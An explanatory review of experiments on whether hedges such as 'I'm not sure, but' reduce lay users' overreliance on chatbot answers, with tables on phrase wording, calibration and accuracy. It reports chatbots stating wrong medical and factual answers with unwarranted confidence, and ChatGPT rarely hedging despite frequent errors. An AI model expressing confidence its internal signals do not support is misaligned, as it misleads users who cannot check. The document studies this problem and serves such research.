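# Hedged answers as a check on lay overreliance on language models

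## Why would a lay user need a model to say it is unsure?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage. This lets them answer almost any question fluently, but some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. Catching the mistake from the content takes expertise that a lay user lacks. One proposed remedy is the hedge, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." that signals doubt about the answer. The hope is that users who see a hedge will check the answer before acting on it.

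Health is an obvious place to worry about overreliance. One in four American adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people described in Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments* (2026), which reports the survey, says nearly all the people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. That measures satisfaction, though, and someone who couldn't spot a wrong answer might well call it helpful too.

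### A wrong answer about an acne drug

A person with acne who has heard of the drug spironolactone might want to know whether the FDA, the American drug regulator, has approved it for acne. In July 2023, researchers put that question to Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search assistant. The answer began: "Yes, Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne." It then explained that doctors mainly use the drug for heart failure and high blood pressure but sometimes prescribe it for acne. The "yes" was wrong because the FDA had not approved the drug for acne at the time, although doctors did prescribe it for that use. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected the answer for a 404-person experiment on hedging, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* and discussed in the next section.

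The mistake is hard to catch because the answer's second sentence is true, which makes the first more believable. The four numbered references that follow make the answer look as if it has been checked, but one is just a link to a Bing search for the drug's name. A user who believes the answer will think that a regulator has weighed this drug's risks and benefits for her condition.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, starts from how listeners protect themselves in ordinary conversation. They ask how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim is. People who turn to a chatbot for information often lack the knowledge to judge plausibility, and they can't see the process that produced the answer. They have only the answer itself, so they treat its tone as evidence, whether or not they should. One participant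 in the experiment by Kim and colleagues said that if the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

There is some direct evidence that lay readers can't tell good medical answers from bad ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online health platform. Four physicians graded the model's answers and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group. The researchers showed a selection to 300 members of the public over three experiments. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by real doctors, and many were inclined to follow the advice. They guessed correctly whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer about half the time, and were roughly as confident when they were wrong. The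 model is old by now, so the 44% figure is out of date, but there is less reason to think that the public has become better at grading medical advice.

### How much harm a wrong answer does

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in all. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and anyone could decline to answer. Some participants also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that people rarely write about online, and the model got them wrong almost every time. For example, its answer for the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* was a 2007 Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo.

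In the second experiment, with 310 people, participants without the AI withheld an answer on 44% of the questions, mostly by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank, while those who could consult the AI withheld an answer on 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI available. In the experiment that asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have dropped a correct answer, or one they would have reached, for a wrong suggestion.

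Financial stakes helped a little. In one experiment, participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Among those with the AI, the stakes raised "I don't know" replies from 2% to 8% and accuracy from 11% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right under the same stakes. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do above search results. With no money at stake, the unrequested advice cut "I don't know" replies from 35% to 1%.

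Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI would fail, so the 9% figure does not estimate how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. Stronger models available in July 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often got the other questions right, though all of them missed Monica's car. The participants had no way of knowing that this AI was bad at film details, and if most chatbot answers they had met before were fine, deferring to it was arguably reasonable. Like the person asking about spironolactone, they had nothing in front of them to distinguish this answer from a good one. The study does not show whether a hedge would have brought back the "I don't know" replies, because the researchers did not vary how doubtful the advice sounded.

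*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gives a reason for lay users not to simply ignore chatbots. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting but wrong first answer, and varied whether the AI's advice was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46% correct, compared with 71% when they had correct advice and roughly 31% when they had faulty advice. Ignoring the AI would have avoided the loss from faulty advice but given up the larger gain from correct advice, so participants needed a way to tell which kind they were getting.

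Tone is currently a poor guide to whether a model's answer is reliable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a set of samples and received false information in a more or less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can beat chemotherapy as a cancer treatment, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry's (2026) report for Penn State, where Sundar works. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style suppresses people's usual sense of machines as mechanical and without judgment.

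Liao and Sundar also varied how people could check the answer: the screen showed nothing extra, a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, an optional verification button, or a mandatory one. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with. A chatty answer is also not necessarily a confident one, and people who rate a claim as credible may not act on it by, for example, skipping chemotherapy. Still, the icon result suggests a lesson for hedging. A hedge is useful only if it helps people tell which answers are wrong, and a notice that appears with every answer can't do that.

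### Hedges, plain statements and reliance

The same wrong answer about spironolactone can be worded in several ways. The hedged versions below are shortened from ones Kim and colleagues wrote for their participants.

| Wording | What it signals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Neither doubt nor certainty, explicitly | "Yes, spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." |
| Strengthener | Certainty | "I'm sure spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." |
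| First-person hedge | The model's own doubt | "I'm not sure, but it seems like spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." |
| Impersonal hedge | Doubt about the matter itself | "There is uncertainty, but it seems like spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." |

Readers don't treat a plain statement as neutral. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 25 people saw trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that expressed certainty. The group was small and the game artificial, but if the pattern holds, leaving out hedges can mislead people about as much as claiming certainty.

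Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. To measure them, experimenters pick questions with known answers, show participants the model's answers, and record whether each participant's final answer agrees with the model's. Agreement with a wrong answer is a sign of overreliance, and disagreement with a right one is a sign of underreliance.

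People can agree with a model without relying on it. Someone who ignores the AI and flips a coin on a yes/no question will match its answer half the time. So a careful experiment includes a group that never sees the AI, and measures reliance by the difference between the groups. The film experiments had such a group, but they could only measure overreliance, because the AI was almost never right.

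Hedges should be judged by how they affect users' trust in both right and wrong answers. Copilot gave the researchers a wrong answer about spironolactone, but it correctly told them that people should take simvastatin (for cholesterol) and Ambien (for sleep) at night. If it had hedged both answers, it might have saved one user from a mistake and led another to reject a correct answer. A model that hedges everything could greatly reduce overreliance and still leave people no better off.

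### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Whether a model hedges the answers that need it depends on its confidence, which researchers judge by several standards, including calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model that gets 70% of medical questions right and attaches "I'm 70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate at all. A user who asks it about spironolactone can't tell whether her answer is more likely to be wrong than any other, because they all carry the same label.

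Faithfulness is the match between a model's stated confidence and its internal confidence. Stated confidence is what the reader sees, in words or as a number. Internal confidence is how likely the answer is to be right, judging by the model's own signals. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, or from how consistent its answers are when they ask the same question many times. If a model answered the spironolactone question twenty times and gave eleven yeses and nine noes, a flat "yes" on any one occasion would be unfaithful. If it gave twenty yeses, the flat "yes" would be faithful even though it is wrong.

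### What has to go right

A hedge would have protected the person asking about spironolactone only if five conditions held. The later sections test these conditions separately, because evidence that one holds gives little reason to think the others do.

1. The model has some signal of its own errors. A model that is wrong in the same way every time, with high internal confidence, gives a hedge nothing to go on.
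2. Its words follow that signal. The doubt could be there in the model's probabilities and never make it into the prose.
3. The reader understands the words. She might take "I'm not sure, but" as good manners, or as a disclaimer that comes with every medical answer.
4. The reader has something better to do than accept the answer. Here she could ask a pharmacist or look up the drug's official label. Not everyone will: Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave people fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot and found that some users always checked its answers and others never did.
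5. The deployed model hedges at all. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, as Ulmer and colleagues recount, yet it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never once declined to answer.

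## Do hedges reduce reliance on wrong answers?

Researchers can study how people respond to hedges by writing the hedges themselves, so they don't need a model that hedges well. Kim and colleagues did this in the experiment that included the spironolactone question. People who saw first-person hedges got more questions right than people who saw the same answers without hedges, mainly because they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. They still accepted about half of the AI's mistakes, and much of the improvement came on answers that had no hedge. Later studies have had mixed results, perhaps partly because some gave readers no way to follow up on their doubts.

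### How the experiment worked

Kim and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to look for a flattering result afterwards. In September 2023 they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Participants answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any source, including the web. Most lay people wouldn't know the answers, and popular search engines didn't display them straight away.

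The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. A no-AI group of 114 people saw only the questions. The other three groups also saw Copilot's answers, presented as coming from a fictional search assistant called "AI system A". In these groups, 104 people saw the answers without hedges, 92 saw first-person hedges on half the answers, and 94 saw impersonal hedges on half. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four, so always agreeing with it would be no more accurate than flipping a coin.

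The researchers also chose at random which answers to hedge. The hedge replaced only the "Yes" or "No" at the start, so they could compare how people treated the same answer with and without it. Because the choice was random, hedged answers were, on average, no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, so the hedges could help only by making people check more or trust the AI less.

Everyone who saw the AI's answers had first read a warning that the answers might be inaccurate "even when they sound convincing." So the experiment tested what hedges add to a general disclaimer, which is close to how people use real chatbots.

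### Accuracy with and without hedges

The table shows the results for the four groups. The percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between questions, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
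| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

People in the no-AI group reached the AI's answer 58.4% of the time without seeing it (top row). Seeing the AI's answers raised that rate to 80.9%, and first-person hedges lowered it to 74.8%. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large.

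Unhedged AI answers made people less accurate. People who saw them got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 74.2% for people who had no AI. This is probably because they relied on the AI instead of searching the web, which worked better. The no-AI group used a web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers. That comparison dates from 2023. Web searches now often show an AI summary at the top of the page, so it has become harder to search the web without using AI.

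First-person hedges raised accuracy by a statistically significant 8.9 points, making up for most of the 10.3 points people lost by having access to the AI. Impersonal hedges raised it by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither group that saw hedges was more accurate than the group with no AI.

On the questions the AI got wrong, however, its answers cut accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%, and first-person hedges raised it only to 47.8%, recovering less than half of the loss. The overall recovery looks larger because the AI helped people on the questions it got right, and the group with first-person hedges kept that benefit. Since the questions had only two possible answers, 47.8% accuracy means that people in this group still accepted the AI's wrong answer 52% of the time.

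The overall figure also depends on the AI being wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, there would be fewer wrong answers for hedges to flag and more right answers that hedges could lead people to doubt. A later section covers how accurate the hedges would then have to be.

### Hedged and unhedged answers

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

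| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.9% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | n/a | 33.0% | n/a |

(The 92.9% comes from the paper's figure. The text has 92.2%, a difference too small to matter.)

In both hedged groups, a hedge made people less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. The gain was slightly larger than the loss, at 15 points against 12 for impersonal hedges. Across right and wrong answers, people in the first-person group were correct on 75.7% of hedged answers and 73.6% of unhedged ones, and people in the impersonal group on 70.3% and 69.4%. Neither group's difference between hedged and unhedged answers was significant.

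The hedges themselves seem to explain only part of the 8.9-point gain. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges, although both groups read the same text. So about 10.6 points of the first-person group's improvement on wrong answers appeared without a hedge. A hedge added another 8.4 points, but only half of the answers had one, so the average effect was about 4 points. On these figures, roughly 70% of the improvement on wrong answers was a general effect of using an AI that sometimes expressed doubt.

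Impersonal hedges showed no sign of this spillover. People who saw them did as badly on unhedged wrong answers (32.8%) as people who never saw a hedge.

One possible explanation is that first-person hedges made people doubt the AI and so be careful with all its answers, while impersonal hedges made them careful only with the question at hand. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). The researchers did not test this explanation, and most people in the first-person group did not mention the AI's limitations.

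Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges and 3.36 in the impersonal group. One of them called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it." That distrust is a problem for a company trying to sell the system, but it may have made this group more accurate.

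### Did people check more?

When the AI was right, the first-person group was slightly more accurate than the group without hedges. If people had just become more suspicious, they should have rejected more right answers and scored lower. This suggests that at least some people responded to their doubts by checking.

Participants' own accounts also suggest that hedges reduced reliance on the AI. In the first-person group, people said they had relied on the AI's answer for 57% of the hedged answers and 73% of the unhedged ones. They said they had used their own web search for 34% and 23%, respectively. Both differences were significant. In written comments from the two hedged groups, 13 participants said the AI's uncertainty had led them to do their own search, 11 said it had led them to use the links in the answer, and 10 said it had led them to disagree with the AI.

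The records of what people clicked are less encouraging. In every group that saw the AI's answers, people opened a link in about a third of them, and hedging made no significant difference. Of the 94 people in the impersonal group, 50 never opened a link and 17 opened at least one for every question. Only the remaining 27 could have been deciding case by case, with or without the help of the hedges. (The study tracked clicks on the AI's links, but only asked people about their own searches.)

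### How strong is the evidence?

The gain in overall accuracy from first-person hedges is the strongest result, because the researchers planned that comparison in advance. The split between right and wrong AI answers was not one of the planned tests, and it rests on little data, since each of the 92 people in the first-person group saw only four wrong answers, about two of them without a hedge. The true spillover could easily be smaller than the measured 10.6 points, or partly due to which people happened to land in which group.

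The results also give designers little basis for choosing between first-person and impersonal hedges. First-person hedges raised accuracy significantly and impersonal ones didn't, but when Kim and colleagues directly compared the groups that saw each kind, the groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the system. The difference in accuracy, 72.8% with first-person hedges against 67.9% with impersonal ones, could be chance. Within groups, impersonal hedges had the clearer effect on agreement. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant drop. The drop in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

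The people in the final sample were probably more attentive than ordinary chatbot users. Kim and colleagues received 656 complete responses and excluded 252, nearly all from people without Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants for good past work. The researchers had little choice, since some responses seemed to come from bots and others were identical copies from several accounts. But they also excluded anyone who couldn't recall well enough which questions they had answered. About 90% of the remaining participants in the hedged groups said they had noticed the AI's uncertainty, which someone skimming an answer on a phone might miss.

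The experiment might also underestimate the effect, because participants answered set questions about other people's drugs and diseases, and someone with a real symptom has more reason to look into a hedged answer. It covered a single session of about 20 minutes, so it did not test whether people would stop noticing hedges after a month of seeing them.

### A null result from Hanoi

In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do found no benefit from hedging. They gave 151 economics students at Hanoi Open University a paragraph about Hollywood from an English exam and asked them one four-option question about it. The students then saw advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The advice always recommended the same wrong answer and gave a misleading explanation. One group saw a confident version, and another saw a hesitant version full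 of words like "perhaps" and "might" and first-person doubts such as "not fully certain".

Of the 49 students who saw the confident version, 22 (45%) chose the right answer and 17 (35%) chose the AI's wrong answer. Of the 30 who saw the hesitant version, 9 (30%) chose the right answer and 12 (40%) chose the AI's. If anything, students did worse with the hesitant version, though neither difference was significant.

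Nguyen and Do suggest that hesitancy came across as intellectual humility and made the AI seem more trustworthy. That is possible, but the study had too few students to say much. For the share of students choosing the AI's wrong answer, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 17 points lower with hedging to 27 points higher. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points, which is inside that range. The accuracy result is harder to reconcile with theirs, because its interval runs from 36 points lower with hedging to 7 points higher, which excludes an accuracy gain as large as the one they found.

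The four-option format may account for some of this. On a yes/no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. The Hanoi students who rejected a wrong answer from the AI still had three options, two of them wrong, so a hedge could have worked as intended and a student could still have chosen incorrectly. Most real questions are more like the four-option ones. For example, someone who stops believing a chatbot's wrong diagnosis still doesn't know the correct one.

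A more basic problem is that the confident advice doesn't seem to have misled the students who saw it immediately. Nguyen and Do had another group of 42 students answer the question before seeing any advice, and 17 of them (40%) picked the same wrong option, slightly more than the 35% who picked it after seeing the confident advice immediately. If the advice didn't make students more likely to choose the wrong answer, there was no such effect for hedging to reduce.

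Among the students who answered before seeing the AI's advice, the number choosing its answer rose from 17 to 27 after they saw it. But this group saw only the confident version, so the study never tested hedging in the setting where wrong advice clearly changed people's minds. The assignment to groups was also a little loose, because it relied on students selecting the top option in a shuffled list.

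The misleading explanation may also have worked against the hedges. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A hedge therefore has to offset more reliance when it is followed by a persuasive argument for the wrong answer than when it is followed by links. The answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment also had explanations, but they came with links that people could follow.

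### Tentative medical advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that the tone of medical advice made little difference. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Eight of the replies were meant to sound confident and seven tentative. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how confident each reply sounded and whether they would follow it.

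For accurate advice, willingness to follow it averaged 5.1 when the reply was confident and 5.2 when it was tentative. People were more willing to follow inaccurate advice when it was tentative, with an average of 3.7 compared with 2.6 for confident replies. Hedging may not explain this difference, because the replies differed in much more than tone. One confident reply told a person with heartburn to "just ignore it" because heartburn is never dangerous, which is easier to recognize as bad advice, whatever its tone, than a tentative reply telling a person with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration."

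"Probably" is also a weak hedge, since it suggests that the chatbot is more likely right than wrong. Participants rated that reply 4.3 for confidence, slightly higher than the confident reply about heartburn, which got 4.0. Denecke and Gabarron had not checked beforehand that the tentative replies sounded tentative. Their results give reason to doubt that readers notice mild hedges, but can't show what would have happened if the same bad advice had begun with "I'm not sure."

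### What happens when readers can't check

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges that appeared only when the AI made a mistake. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, tries to pick it out of 24 similar-looking pieces. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen and has to judge from its message. The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in Britain and asked them to imagine giving the instructions. After each move, participants could accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

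Some participants saw the AI's original messages, and others saw versions that described the chosen piece precisely. Some of these precise versions also had hedges, which the researchers placed in two ways. For one group, they used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For another, they hedged whenever the AI was unsure, which they measured by separately asking it to divide its confidence among all the pieces.

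| | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped a lot by itself, because people could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges only to wrong moves reduced acceptance of those moves by another 21 points and of right moves by 5 points. People who could see the board accepted 30.1% of wrong moves, so well-placed hedges were almost as effective as showing people the board.

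The hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did more harm than good. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by 18.5. For the moves in this study, the AI's stated uncertainty distinguished its right choices from its wrong ones no better than chance. The hedges were therefore about as uninformative as the random ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment, although those did slightly more good than harm.

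The most plausible reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up. When a hedge made them doubt an answer, they could search the web to confirm or correct it. Even a randomly placed hedge can help if it makes people check. The people judging the puzzle moves had no way to check, so a badly placed hedge just made them doubt good moves.

The puzzle study probably exaggerates that harm, because it measured what people said they would do and counted every response except accepting a move as a rejection. In a real game, asking the AI to verify a correct move would take a few seconds and leave the piece where it was.

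In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the group that saw first-person hedges was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging did not improve accuracy in this experiment, but that is a fair description only of the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues displayed an AI's confidence as a score. People accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations than the low-confidence ones, as they should, but their decisions did not improve. The AI's low-confidence cases were also hard for people, so those who rejected its advice had no better answer of their own. Lay users with a medical question will often be in the same position unless they have another source to consult.

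Expressing doubt can discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people saw an AI's uncertainty about individual words, about steps in its reasoning, or about the answer as a whole. Uncertainty about individual words made people agree with the AI more. Uncertainty about the whole answer, the closest of the three to an opening hedge, made people less confident in their own final answers. When people saw uncertainty about the reasoning steps, they opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its information about its own uncertainty. They seem to have used that information instead of checking, which is safe only if the AI expresses doubt where it is wrong.

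## What do readers take a hedge to mean, and which wording works?

A hedge can't help readers who misunderstand it, and psychologists found long before chatbots that people disagree widely about what phrases like "possible" and "likely" mean. Very strong hedges seem to be an exception. When an AI's answer opens with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", nearly everyone says they would look it up. Readers vary in how they respond to milder phrases, and they take an answer with no hedge as a confident one.

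### One phrase, many probabilities

Budescu and Wallsten (1995) studied how people interpret vague words for probability, what changes the interpretation, and how people combine the words with other information when they act. Interpretations vary widely. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, averaging 42%. If a chatbot calls an allergy a "possible" cause of a rash, one reader may think an allergy is unlikely and another may think it is very likely.

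People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes something common or when the outcome is serious. For example, they read "possible" as more likely when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. The usual explanation is that speakers soften bad news out of tact, and listeners correct for it. Someone reading a chatbot's hedged answer about a frightening disease might make the same correction, even if the hedge came from thin evidence rather than tact.

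Some of this confusion goes away between people who know each other. Each person tends to use the same words for a given level of confidence, so a patient can learn what her doctor means by "probably". Ulmer and colleagues doubt that users can learn a chatbot's vocabulary this way, because a model's choice of phrase shifts with the topic and the conversation.

### Words or numbers?

Readers seem to want uncertainty expressed as percentages. Several studies found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words. In one, 50 of 66 Norwegian family doctors said they would rather use words to tell a patient how likely a flu vaccine was to work.

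In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota argue that the evidence that speakers prefer words to numbers is weaker than people assume. Many experiments asked people to choose between a vague phrase and an exact number, so those who picked the phrase might just have wanted to be vague. When another team offered vague numbers, such as "30%–40%", most people chose the numbers. In Juanchich and Sirota's own experiments, people mostly used words for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers for how often something happens, but the difference shrank a lot when they held precision constant.

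Vague wording is sometimes honest, though. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a percentage can look more authoritative than it deserves, since a model doesn't know the true chance that it is right. Readers who are bad with numbers may also misinterpret it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues discuss a compromise in *Verbal probabilities*, which is to put a number next to the words, as in "likely (about 70%)". This would at least stop one reader from taking "likely" as 55% and another as 95%.

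### Whose doubt is it?

"I'm not sure whether the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne" and "It's unclear whether the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne" sound about equally doubtful but suggest different causes. The first-person hedge suggests that the speaker doesn't know something that others may know, while the impersonal hedge suggests that nobody really knows because the evidence is missing or conflicting.

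A reader who takes the wording seriously should respond differently to the two hedges. The first-person hedge implies that the model doesn't know the answer, so she can ask a pharmacist. If the evidence itself is unclear, as the impersonal hedge implies, the pharmacist won't know either. What the FDA has approved is public record, so the impersonal hedge would mislead her here. On a question that researchers still dispute, the first-person hedge would mislead her by suggesting that a better-informed source could settle it.

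Impersonal phrasing may also make a doubtful claim seem better supported. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on human speakers in which "It is 60% certain" seemed more trustworthy than "I am 60% certain", while the first-person version seemed more agreeable and engaging. If the same holds for chatbots, impersonal wording partly weakens a hedge's warning. Kim and colleagues' experiment found a similar pattern, though it may be due to chance.

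### Which phrases make people check?

The most detailed evidence on phrases from an AI comes from Zhou and colleagues' 25-person trivia game. The AI's replies opened with phrases that language models often produce. The table shows, for a selection of these phrases, how often people relied on the reply instead of choosing to look up the answer.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the AI |
|---|---|
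| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| Plain statements (average) | 86% |

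The strongest hedges worked on almost everyone. It made no difference whether the model said it was unsure ("I'm not sure") or said the matter was unclear ("It's not entirely clear"), but this was a weak test because both openings also contained "maybe". That word by itself cut reliance to 16%, which left little room for the rest of the wording to have an effect.

Phrases in the middle of the table divided people. With "I think it's", 11 of the 25 relied on the AI and 14 didn't. They may have understood the phrase differently, or they may have understood it the same way but disagreed about how sure the AI had to be before they would rely on it. Either way, a designer who uses "I think" as a warning can expect many readers not to take it as one.

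Reliance on the phrases in the middle of the table is also hard to predict. "Probable" and "likely" are near-synonyms, yet 24% of participants relied on the first and 68% on the second. Some of the smaller gaps are surely noise, since each of the 25 participants accounts for four percentage points. For example, people relied on "It is likely" more often than on "It's very likely" (56%), and reliance on "I am confident" was 8 points higher than on "I'm confident". But the gap between "probable" and "likely" is 11 people, which is harder to put down to chance.

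The table is more useful for ranking phrases than for predicting what users will do. Participants saw no actual answer that might have persuaded them, and choosing to look something up later took no effort. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people read a full answer and had to do any searching themselves, and they still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that came with a first-person hedge.

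### Silence reads as confidence

People treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one, as the 86% for plain statements shows. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that models hedge without being asked and save plain statements for high-confidence answers.

A larger study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), supports the finding. In a similar game, its 135 bilingual participants relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners such as "I'm 100% certain". Perhaps such phrases remind people that the answer could be wrong.

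*What large language models know and what people think they know*, a 2025 paper led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, reports that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to its actual accuracy.

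If a model hedges only some of its answers, readers might trust the rest more. Kim and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment, but their participants had only eight questions to get used to the system. A regular user might come to take a missing hedge as a sign that the answer is reliable.

### The same hedge in another language

To compare languages, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person judged 30 openings in English and 30 in the other language, on difficult geography questions. Because the same people judged both, differences between languages are less likely to come from some participants being more cautious than others.

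Hedges worked about as well in French and German as in English, but people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues' explanation is that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so these phrases reveal less about how sure the speaker is. In their tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed this custom and hedged more often in Japanese than in English. Counting hedges could therefore overstate how well Japanese users were protected, because they gave the hedges less weight.

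People also relied on strengtheners more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%), German (62%) or French (55%). The same custom might explain this, since certainty stands out more in a language where people seldom express it.

These comparisons are limited because the openings weren't translations of each other. The researchers collected phrases that models had produced in each language and had speakers of that language sort them by strength, and the sorters often disagreed. Some of the Japanese phrases sorted as hedges may simply have been milder. The participants also had advanced English and came from an online research platform, so they may not read Japanese hedges the way most Japanese people do. Still, testing a hedge on Americans gives a developer little evidence about how it will work on Japanese readers.

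### Is a moderate tone best?

Xu, Song and Lee reported in 2025 that people trusted an AI most, were most satisfied and performed best when its advice conveyed medium uncertainty rather than low or high, however accurate the AI was. The 156 participants used the advice while playing Codenames, a game in which players use a one-word clue to guess which words on a board belong together.

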